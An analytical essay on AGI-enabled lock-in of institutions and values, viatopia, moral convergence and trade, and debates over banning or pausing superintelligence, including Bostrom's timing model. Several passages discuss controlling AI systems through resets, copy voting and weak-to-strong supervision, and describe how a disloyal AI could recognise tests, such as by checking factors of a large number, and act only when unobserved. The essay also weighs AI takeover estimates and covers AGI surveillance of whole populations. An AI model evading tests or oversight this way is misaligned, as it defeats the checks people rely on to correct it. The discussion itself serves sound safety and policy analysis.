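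Nobody could learn from experience alone that a society's risks are falling this fast. The chance of surviving the first ten centuries is 90% in the top row, 81% in the middle and 74% at the bottom, so people whose society had survived them would still know little about which row described it. A guarantee would need a mechanism that makes the risks shrink. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that such a mechanism exists, and otherwise expected a constant risk, could claim only a 24% chance (0.3 × 0.81) that the society would last forever.

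### How AI could make an institution last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim only that people could build such an institution, not that anyone will. To last, it would have to preserve its values, keep acting on them, and prevent anyone or anything from destroying it.

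Writing preserves only a little of what the writer thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology. But an AGI that had spent years discussing a constitution with its founders could say how they would have wanted it applied to such a dilemma. A digital copy of a founder's brain could do the same, if copying brains becomes possible. Both would be stored as data, which computers can copy exactly.

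Suppose each copy of a bit independently has a 1% chance of flipping between checks, and at each check the computer resets every copy to the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000, with five about once in 100,000, and with 11 about four times in 10 billion. If the institution added two copies every century, the risk from such errors would fall by much more than half each century, so the total over all centuries would be finite. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also spread its copies around the Earth and eventually to other planets.

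An AI can store its instructions perfectly and still not follow them. Finnveden and colleagues think alignment would be easier for an institution like this than for today's developers. They reason that the institution would need only human-level AI, that the AI's values could differ slightly from the founders', and that the institution could use slow and expensive methods if no rival was allowed to overtake it.

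A harder problem is that an AI working in the real world has to learn, and learning might shift its values even if every calculation is correct. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state. For an important decision, it could start several copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and take a majority vote. It could also use AI systems that have learned little to supervise those that have learned a lot. If some argument kept changing the minds of its AI systems, the institution could stop them from hearing it, and in the extreme it could halt all philosophy and technological progress.

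Natural disasters would be a small threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that they have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that constant rate, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of avoiding both for a million years. An AI civilisation should do much better because it wouldn't need food. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which kills crops, but machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

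To deal with human opponents, the institution could assign an AGI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that do roughly as many calculations as a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. If the price fell a thousandfold, the cost would be about $90 per person a year. Such a fall is not far-fetched, since the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

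### What would defeat the argument

Finnveden and colleagues say they have solid arguments about storing values and resisting attack, but they are less sure that an institution could keep acting on its values. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't list and rule out every possible source of drift.

Majority votes protect against random drift but not against drift that affects every copy in the same way. If a new argument persuades all the copies to change, they will vote for the change. Resetting them only helps until they hear the argument again. Testers also can't produce every situation that an AI might meet. For example, a disloyal AI could wait to act until it saw the factors of a number too large for the testers to factorise. It could check them with one multiplication, and would then know that it wasn't in a test. The institution might find such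 a plan by examining the AI's internal workings, but that depends on progress in interpretability that nobody can promise.

The argument also assumes that the institution starts with military and economic dominance. It might never gain that dominance, or a rival might later build AI that the institution's supervisors couldn't understand. Finnveden and colleagues are somewhat uncertain about cyberattacks, which might do more damage if power were very centralised. Alien civilisations could be as strong as the institution, though it probably wouldn't meet any for billions of years.

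It's also possible that moral inquiry leads everyone who does it honestly to similar conclusions. If so, an institution could keep very different values only by refusing to inquire. That would be good for most people, but the institutions most able to resist change would be the ones least interested in whether they were right.

Finnveden and colleagues put at least a 20% probability on it being feasible for a society to more likely than not last a trillion years, if it met no aliens. A 20% chance that a dictator could rule that long is a very good reason to prevent dictatorship, but it is almost useless as an assurance that a good society would last.

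### From a few years of power to permanent power

MacAskill builds on this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He is interested in events that could go either way, would have effects for a large part of civilisation's lifetime, and would predictably change how good the future is. The term *lock-in*, meaning a state that nobody can leave, is too narrow for this, because a ruler who could change course but never will has the same effect as one who can't.

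MacAskill doesn't think making a society last would take a world government. A single country could have an AGI enforce its constitution, and two countries could have their military and police AI systems enforce a treaty between them, if each could verify the other's systems. A country could also reload the original AGI to check whether the AI systems enforcing the constitution still hold to their original goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them about the US Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

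Technology could also remove several causes of past change, such as the deaths of rulers. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. People might also modify their own minds. A religious believer, for example, could make himself permanently certain of his faith.

The ability to design new minds might matter most. A dictator who could choose his subjects' preferences wouldn't need to watch or frighten them, because they would sincerely support him. Values could also become fixed without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, well-meaning parents and companies could end it by giving every new mind the values that seemed right at the time.

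In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government first secures its power for ten years. It uses those years to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Ten such stages would cover more than 10,000 years. If each stage had a 10% risk of failure, the government would have about a 35% chance of getting through all ten. If it faced a 10% risk every decade instead, it would have practically no chance of lasting that long. To have any chance of lasting forever, it would have to reduce the risk from stage to stage quickly enough that the risks add up to a finite total.

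Rulers have often wanted this kind of permanence but rarely achieved it. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars in southern France, which began in 1209, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 their faith had disappeared from Europe. But Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Ageing may also matter less than the Stalin example implies. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so immortality would help them little without protection from rebellion and invasion. MacAskill expects AI to provide that protection as well. This is plausible, but he describes mechanisms without giving evidence that they would work together.

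### Permanent mistakes

Whatever makes a guarantee hard to break also makes its mistakes hard to correct. Suppose founders write 20 basic rules and have a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently. Their chance of getting all 20 right is about 12%, so if nobody can change the rules, the society probably has at least one permanent mistake.

A simple model shows when it is better to allow changes. A rule has a probability q of being wrong at the start. If people can amend it, then in each century they correct a wrong rule with probability a and spoil a right one with probability b. In the long run, the rule is right a fraction a/(a + b) of the time. A rule that nobody can change is right with probability 1 − q forever. Allowing amendments is therefore better in the long run if

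a/b > (1 − q)/q

If founders have a 90% chance of being right, the right-hand side is 9, so amendments are worth allowing only if people are more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong rule as to spoil a right one. If a is 20% and b is 1%, the amendable rule is right about 95% of the time. If b is 5%, it is right only 80% of the time, and the founders would have done better to forbid changes. The case for forbidding changes gets stronger as founders become more confident, which is worrying because fanatics are very confident and could use the same reasoning to make their rules permanent.

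In the model, people can always recover from a bad change, but some changes remove the ability to make others. If a society has a constant 1% chance per century of falling under a permanent dictatorship, it has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 centuries. An open society therefore has to prevent some changes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist all sources of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

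Some constitutions already have clauses that nobody may lawfully amend. Under the original US Constitution, no amendment before 1808 could allow Congress to ban the import of slaves. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. If enough states had ratified the 1861 amendment, and an AGI had faithfully enforced it, the Thirteenth Amendment would have been void.

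Constitutional clauses that forbid amendment have also failed to protect things worth keeping. In 1884 France prohibited any amendment to its republican form of government, but in July 1940, after a military defeat, its parliament gave full powers to Marshal Pétain and the republic ended. The constitution of Honduras forbade any change to its ban on re-electing presidents. In 2015 the Supreme Court set the ban aside, and the sitting president won another term two years later.

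Germany's 1949 constitution has a clause forbidding amendments that would affect the basic principles of human dignity and democracy, and both the clause and the democracy have survived for 77 years. Wealth and friendly neighbours may have done more than the clause to help the democracy survive. The clause is narrow enough that German legislators have been able to amend other parts of the constitution more than 60 times.

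These clauses all depended on people who could ignore them. That weakness allowed the French republic to be abolished, but it would also have let Americans abolish slavery even if the 1861 amendment protecting it had passed. If AGI enforced such clauses, people could no longer ignore them, whether they protected a republic or slavery. Founders who used AGI this way would have to be right about what they protected, which is a good reason to protect very little.

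### Protecting the ability to change course

Several philosophers have proposed securing a society's ability to improve, without deciding in advance what it should become. Popper favoured *piecemeal engineering*, in which people identify the most urgent problems and solve them one at a time, without any plan for an ideal society. He also valued democracy mainly because it lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed.

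In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill agrees that utopian plans have a terrible record, but he thinks piecemeal reform gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once. For example, a rule of solving the most urgent problem doesn't tell people whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to improve security. This criticism is fair, though a follower of Popper could answer that slowing down keeps more options open. Piecemeal reform has more trouble with mistakes that show up only after people can no longer reverse them.

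MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted the *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what kind of future would be best before committing to one. With help from superintelligence, it might not take long. However, someone has to keep the peace in the meantime and stop impatient groups from settling the question by force. Whoever does this will be very powerful and may not want the period to end. The debate could also end without a decision. Finnveden and colleagues point out that people might slowly become so confident in their values that they would never depart far from them, and nobody could say exactly when this happened.

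Robert Nozick described a framework of many communities, each free to pursue its own idea of utopia. People could leave any community, and no community could impose its vision on the others. This would let people compare ways of life by trying them, and a mistake in one community wouldn't ruin the rest. But the right to leave would do little to protect a digital mind whose designers made it want to stay. The framework would need rules about what minds a community may create, and an authority strong enough to enforce them everywhere.

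MacAskill's own proposal, viatopia, covers all societies that are on course for a near-best future, so the long reflection and Nozick's framework might both be examples. He defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would give. If extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible outcome is worth 1:

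- A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 0.9 and a 40% chance of one worth 0.05 has an expected value of 0.56, so it is a viatopia.
- A society certain to reach a future worth 0.4 is not, however pleasant and safe it may be.
- A society with a 55% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 45% chance of extinction is a viatopia, with an expected value of 0.55.

A viatopia is therefore a very good bet but not a guarantee. MacAskill's numerical definition allows a society with a 45% chance of extinction, though he would presumably reject one, since he lists very low catastrophic risk among the things a viatopia might need. For people who don't think value can be measured on this kind of scale, he instead defines a viatopia as having a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. This second definition is much closer to what someone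 seeking a guarantee wants.

The illustrative figures in MacAskill's *Better Futures* give the present world an expected value of about 0.08 (0.8 × 0.1). To meet the threshold, a viatopia would need an expected value about six times as high.

### Which conditions could people check?

MacAskill gives a provisional list of what a viatopia might need. A society would want some of these things whatever its goals, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. Others help it choose its direction, such as keeping options open, good debate and enough stability that no one can easily overturn the arrangement. People could check parts of this list before relying on it.

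| Condition | What people could check beforehand | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and technology | How much the economy produces and who receives it | Whether people will use the wealth well |
| Very low catastrophic risk | Safeguards, inspections and past accidents | Whether the yearly risk is one in 1,000 or one in a million |
| Ability to avoid war and make deals | Treaties, inspection rights and penalties | Whether the parties will comply once one is much stronger |
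| Open options | Whether people can remove leaders, change laws and move away | Whether the AI systems that enforce these rights are secretly loyal to someone |
| Reflection and debate | Free speech, a choice of AI advisers, and how well groups answer factual questions | Whether better moral arguments win |
| Stability | Which bodies must agree to a change | Whether the arrangement would survive events that nobody foresaw |

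An auditor could report on most of the middle column, but not on whether the society passes the 50% threshold. That would require knowing which futures are best, and MacAskill proposed viatopia because nobody knows that. He would answer that lost travellers can sensibly head for higher ground before they know their destination. That is a good reason to want the items on the list, but we still wouldn't know how likely a society that has them is to end up somewhere good.

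The practical proposals are also preliminary. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* calls its concrete suggestions "just potential actions, at this stage".

### Would an open society find the good?

A society could keep all its options open and still never choose a good one. MacAskill and Moorhouse examine this problem in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) by asking whether, in reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it.

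There are some hopeful signs. People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. Over the last few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, adopted democracy and treated women more equally. Many moral disputes are partly about facts, such as what would happen if euthanasia were legal, and superintelligent advisers could settle the factual questions. People will also be much richer, and someone who already has everything she wants for herself may spend more on others.

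MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that any of this is enough. People who disagree about what makes a life good can all support curing diseases, because health is useful for almost everything. With more advanced technology, they could each pursue what they value for its own sake, and their goals might then differ greatly. One person might want a life of pure bliss that another might find empty. Social pressure also hides disagreement. For example, the Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

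Past moral progress often relied on victims who could protest, strike and persuade. Chickens can't do this, and designers could create digital minds that never complain. People today also learned their values from the society they are judging, so it is unsurprising that they think values have improved.

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people's moral views could move further apart the more they reflect. They compare reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but if they walk 100 miles in slightly different directions, they end up far apart. The comparison illustrates the worry well but doesn't support it, because it assumes that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers can discover, more reflection could bring people closer together.

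Even then, people might not act on what they discovered. If the moral truth is very strange or demanding, some people will ignore it, and others will choose advisers who won't tell them about it. Politicians already tend to pick advisers who share their worldview. If there are no moral truths, agreement seems even less likely. Two people who both decide to maximise happiness could still disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kind of mind should have them.

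Billionaires' giving also provides little evidence that great wealth makes people spend mainly on others. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This figure may understate their generosity, since some plan to give much more when they die.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with happy beings. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the rest, both get nearly everything they want. So even one person in a million holding the right view might be enough for a good outcome, if they can bargain with the others.

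Compromise can help even when two groups want exactly the same resources. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that rivals with different values may each expect to do better by agreeing than by fighting for everything. For example, if two equally matched groups fight a war that destroys a fifth of the resources, each can expect 40% of the original total, compared with 50% if they divide the resources peacefully.

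That still gives each group only half, and trade can't add much if both want as much as possible of very specific and incompatible things. A group with the right values but only 1% of the resources might then achieve only about 1% of what was possible.

Threats could be worse. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care pay him. If suffering is much easier to create than happiness, or counts for much more, carrying out a few threats could cancel out almost everything good. Suppose that 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats and the rest are spent well, and that each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If extinction counts as zero, the total is 0.99 − (0.01 × 100) = −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse haven't studied threats in depth and note that very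 little has been published about them, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely.

After weighing these arguments, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. He and Moorhouse think trade is the most likely route to a mostly-great future, but only under the right conditions. One is that power stays widely spread, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. Another is that the majority doesn't ban things that only a minority cares about.

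An open society may also not stay open long enough for people to agree or trade. Suppose that in each century it has a probability c of reaching a good and lasting settlement and a probability k of someone seizing permanent control. Its chance of eventually reaching the good settlement is c/(c + k), or about 67% if c is 2% and k is 1%. Halving k raises this to 80%, and so does doubling c by finding the right values twice as fast. Reducing the risk of a takeover is easier to plan for, because nobody knows how to double the speed of moral progress, but people already know many ways to make it harder for one group to take control, such as dividing command of the army and police between several bodies and requiring all of them to approve any change to the AI systems that carry out orders.

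## Should powerful AI wait for a guarantee?

Nobody can yet guarantee that transformative AI will turn out well, and perhaps nobody ever will. People still have to decide whether developers may go ahead without a guarantee. Some campaigners and legislators want a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and others want a permanent ban. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated that people alive today could lose more years of life from a long wait than they would gain.

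### Who should have to prove what

A burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Courts put it on the prosecutor because most people think jailing the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty. The evidence about superintelligence is likely to be inconclusive for a long time, so whoever bears the burden will probably lose the argument.

Companies can sell most software without prior approval, and anyone who wants to stop them has to show that it does harm. But drug companies have to show that a medicine works and is reasonably safe before they can sell it. There are good reasons to treat the builders of superintelligence like drug companies. They know more about their systems than anyone else and would collect much of the profit. Most of the people who would suffer if superintelligence went badly never agreed to the risk, and nobody could compensate them for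 extinction.

The main reply is that refusing approval also harms people. A medicines regulator that never approved anything would let many patients die. But this justifies lowering the standard of proof, not shifting the burden of proof to someone else. Regulators approve drugs with known and occasionally fatal side effects if the benefits are large enough, and the company still has to supply the evidence.

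Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A House of Commons committee found in autumn 2026 that AI companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants ministers to decide what risks society should accept. A new regulator could then demand independent checks of companies' safety claims and pause risky training. This division of work is sensible within one country, but British ministers have no mandate to choose a level of extinction risk for people in other countries.

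A developer can fairly bear the burden of proof for the behaviour and specification of its own systems. But it can't show that everybody's systems together will make a good society, or that the society will last, because both depend on other companies, governments and voters. Requiring each developer to prove all four conditions would therefore amount to a permanent ban on powerful AI.

### Demands for a ban

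The best-known demand is the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is a single sentence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that nobody should lift before two conditions hold:

1. There is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
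2. There is "strong public buy-in".

More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the statement against building superintelligence for now by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. In the organisers' own polling, which Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

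The first condition requires agreement among scientists, which is less than proof. Scientists could reach a consensus on strong but incomplete evidence, as they do about medicines. The statement doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or how many dissenters would break it. The second condition concerns consent, not evidence of safety. It addresses the complaint that a few companies are taking a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Neither condition requires anyone to show that the resulting society would be good.

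On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a British bill that goes further. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops one could go to prison for life, and a company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The draft also bans work on automating AI research.

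The draft has no clause lifting the ban if someone shows that superintelligence is safe. Someone who set out to build a superintelligence couldn't use compliance with a safety code as a defense, though a judge would consider their precautions at sentencing. Since the definition of superintelligence depends on what a system *can* do, even a perfect proof that it would never attack anyone wouldn't make it legal. The developer would have to show that it was incapable of overpowering the state. The draft doesn't require certainty about its own enforcement. It calls for a worldwide treaty with inspections that give "a reasonable degree of assurance" that countries are complying.

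More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government says a ban is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers are considering narrower measures against threats to national security. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support, so this one has little chance of passing.

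In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a similar bill on 3 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced AI development only until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

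The summary defines superintelligence very broadly, to include any AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a court might decide that some existing models already do. Sanders and Casar hadn't released the full text when they announced the bill, and Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that it was unclear how much support they would get. In *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Pinsent Masons considers the bill unlikely to get far because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favour faster AI development.

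Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed halting the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this as a law that keeps companies from releasing products that threaten people's livelihoods, their rights or humanity's future. It would be easy to check whether Congress had passed a law, but the moratorium would end even if the law was a bad one.

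### Going slower without stopping

Several people who run or advise AI companies want to slow AI development without banning it. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

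ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That would be true if safety research made no progress, because reaching the same danger a year later is no safer. Miotti does think that no technical solution is in sight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, partly agrees. In a post quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), he says that the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. But if researchers can still make progress, the lack of a plan is a reason to want more time.

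In November 2026 OpenAI proposed two principles for shared standards. One would limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. The other would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the test to be whether people can still monitor the models, which has become harder as models have improved. The company adds that if building superintelligence meant that people lost control of their own future, it would prefer not to build it at all.

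In its first principle, OpenAI writes that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On this view, a proof of good behaviour wouldn't be enough to justify building the most capable system possible.

OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to calculate but an imperfect guide to danger, because training a model to act on its own could make it far more dangerous without making it any better at predicting text. OpenAI would use other evaluations too, and concedes that applying the standards will take judgement. It hasn't explained what perplexity would count as too far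 above human level.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to be head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, has made a case for slowing down. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, where he spoke only for himself, he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that humans could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die.

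Christiano's best-known estimate, that the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip", assumes that people build AI as quickly as they can and in the easiest way. He hopes the real chance is much lower because he expects people to take more care, but he thinks it remains exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He also says that any such figure is an opinion, because nobody has a model or a record of similar events from which to calculate one.

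He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down much more sharply later. This is much more achievable than a guarantee. A government could check whether it has the legal power and technical means to stop a training run, even if it did not know how to prove that the trained system would be safe.

### The case against waiting

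About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and slow ageing, each year of delay would result in many deaths that it could have prevented. The number of preventable deaths is uncertain, because even a perfect cure would take time to reach everyone and might never reach the poor.

If one country waits to build powerful AI, others can still go ahead. The British government used this argument against a legal power to shut down AI in an emergency, saying that blocking models in Britain wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Miotti replies in Persuasion that a few companies control the supply of advanced chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. He thinks countries could use this to enforce a ban on superintelligence, but that within a few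 years building it might take so little hardware that a ban would be unenforceable.

Competition from rivals is at least as good a reason for an agreement as it is for speed. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* lists four ways a race could end: agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy each other's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. Only the first looks safe, and some of the racers say they would accept it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei said something similar in February, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

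A reply to Miotti, also in Persuasion, argues that there is nothing to wait for, because intelligence is not a single quantity on which a machine could overtake people, self-improvement always levels off, and AI systems won't develop goals of their own. It adds that these systems are easier to understand than older software because people can now read a chatbot's reasoning.

The point about intelligence is reasonable but matters little, because the British bill defines superintelligence by its ability to overpower a state. Self-improvement probably does level off eventually, but possibly far above human ability. Recent events count against the other two claims. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September statement to Parliament, Britain's AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that in several incidents over the summer AI agents had done things their operators never intended. OpenAI finds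 its models harder to monitor as they improve, even though it can read far more of their reasoning than the public can.

The same reply lists earlier technologies, including the printing press, railways, aviation and nuclear energy, and says that the best results came from clear official standards and procedures that kept costs low. Nobody proved beforehand that railways would be good for society, and requiring such proof would have delayed them indefinitely. This is a strong objection to demanding certainty, but a weaker one to demanding any proof at all, because people could learn from an early train crash and improve the next train, whereas they might not recover from a failure of powerful AI.

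The list also includes recombinant DNA, which suggests a middle way. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. The next year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed on precautions that allowed most of the work to resume without a guarantee of safety.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most detailed argument against a long wait. Because everyone alive will eventually die, he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

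In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. Successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, then launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33%.

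That model allows only two choices, now or never. In the next one, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of catastrophe today, and r the rate at which research reduces it. The best time to launch is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or immediately, if this is negative. The formula gives the following waits.

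| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% | Launch when the risk reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0% |

In this model, the longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and progress in reducing it is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is slow, waiting is pointless because people die in the meantime and the risk hardly changes, and if progress is fast, a long wait is unnecessary. The risk at launch is never zero, so nobody should wait for a guarantee.

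Bostrom then finds that valuing future years less usually lengthens the wait, as does assuming that an extra decade matters less to someone who already has centuries. Expecting a better life after deployment shortens it. His most important change to the model is to let the speed of safety research vary. He expects research to speed up sharply when developers have a system capable of AGI that they can study directly, then slow down once the easy problems are solved. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

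In another version, developers don't know the risk at the start but can run tests. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, so a few passes hardly distinguish them. Even weak tests help, since developers can launch sooner after a series of passes and later after failures. But this assumes that a dangerous system doesn't recognise the tests and behave well in them.

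Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might refuse a later one that mattered more. An exemption for national security could push the work into military laboratories. Chips would keep improving in the meantime, so AI might advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. A short pause could also become permanent if the people in charge kept postponing the launch a little longer. He thinks the least risky kind is one where the leading developer spends its lead on extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. He notes that today's leads are only a few months.

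The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as mostly an argument for rushing ahead. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper worries that people will cite its calculation in favour of acceleration and forget how much it assumes away. Bostrom says in the same discussion that he doesn't claim his stance is the correct one, only that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also writes in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy.

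The surgery comparison overlooks consent, which matters for the burden of proof. A patient consents to her own operation, but a company that launches superintelligence risks the lives of eight billion people, whose interests differ. Suppose research reduces the risk by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live eight more years should want a launch once the risk falls to 54%, while someone who expects to live 60 more should want to wait until it falls to 13%. Averaging their life expectancies doesn't give the older person a right to risk the younger one's life.

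### How much improvement is worth a year?

A simpler calculation shows what a year's delay has to achieve. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1 and a disaster is worth −1. The chance of a good outcome is 80%, and each year of delay reduces the value of a good outcome by 1%. Going ahead now is worth

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

If people wait a year and the chance of a good outcome becomes p, going ahead is then worth 0.99p − (1 − p), or 1.99p − 1. This is more than 0.6, the value of going ahead now, if p is above 1.6/1.99, or about 0.804. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than about 0.4 percentage points, which is a small improvement to expect from a year of serious safety work.

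With the same numbers, waiting a year for a perfect guarantee would gain nothing if the chance of a good outcome is already 99.5%. Going ahead now is worth 0.995 − 0.005 = 0.99, and a certain good outcome a year later would also be worth 0.99.

Suppose now that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year.

| Years of waiting | Chance of disaster | Value of a good outcome | Expected value |
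|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 4.1% | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 30 | 0.8% | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The best plan is to wait about 15 years and then accept a 4% chance of disaster. Waiting 50 years, until the risk is about one in 1,000, is no better than going ahead today. These numbers would be very different if research were faster or slower, but waiting eventually stops being worthwhile as long as delay does some harm and progress gets harder.

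That point depends heavily on how bad a disaster is.

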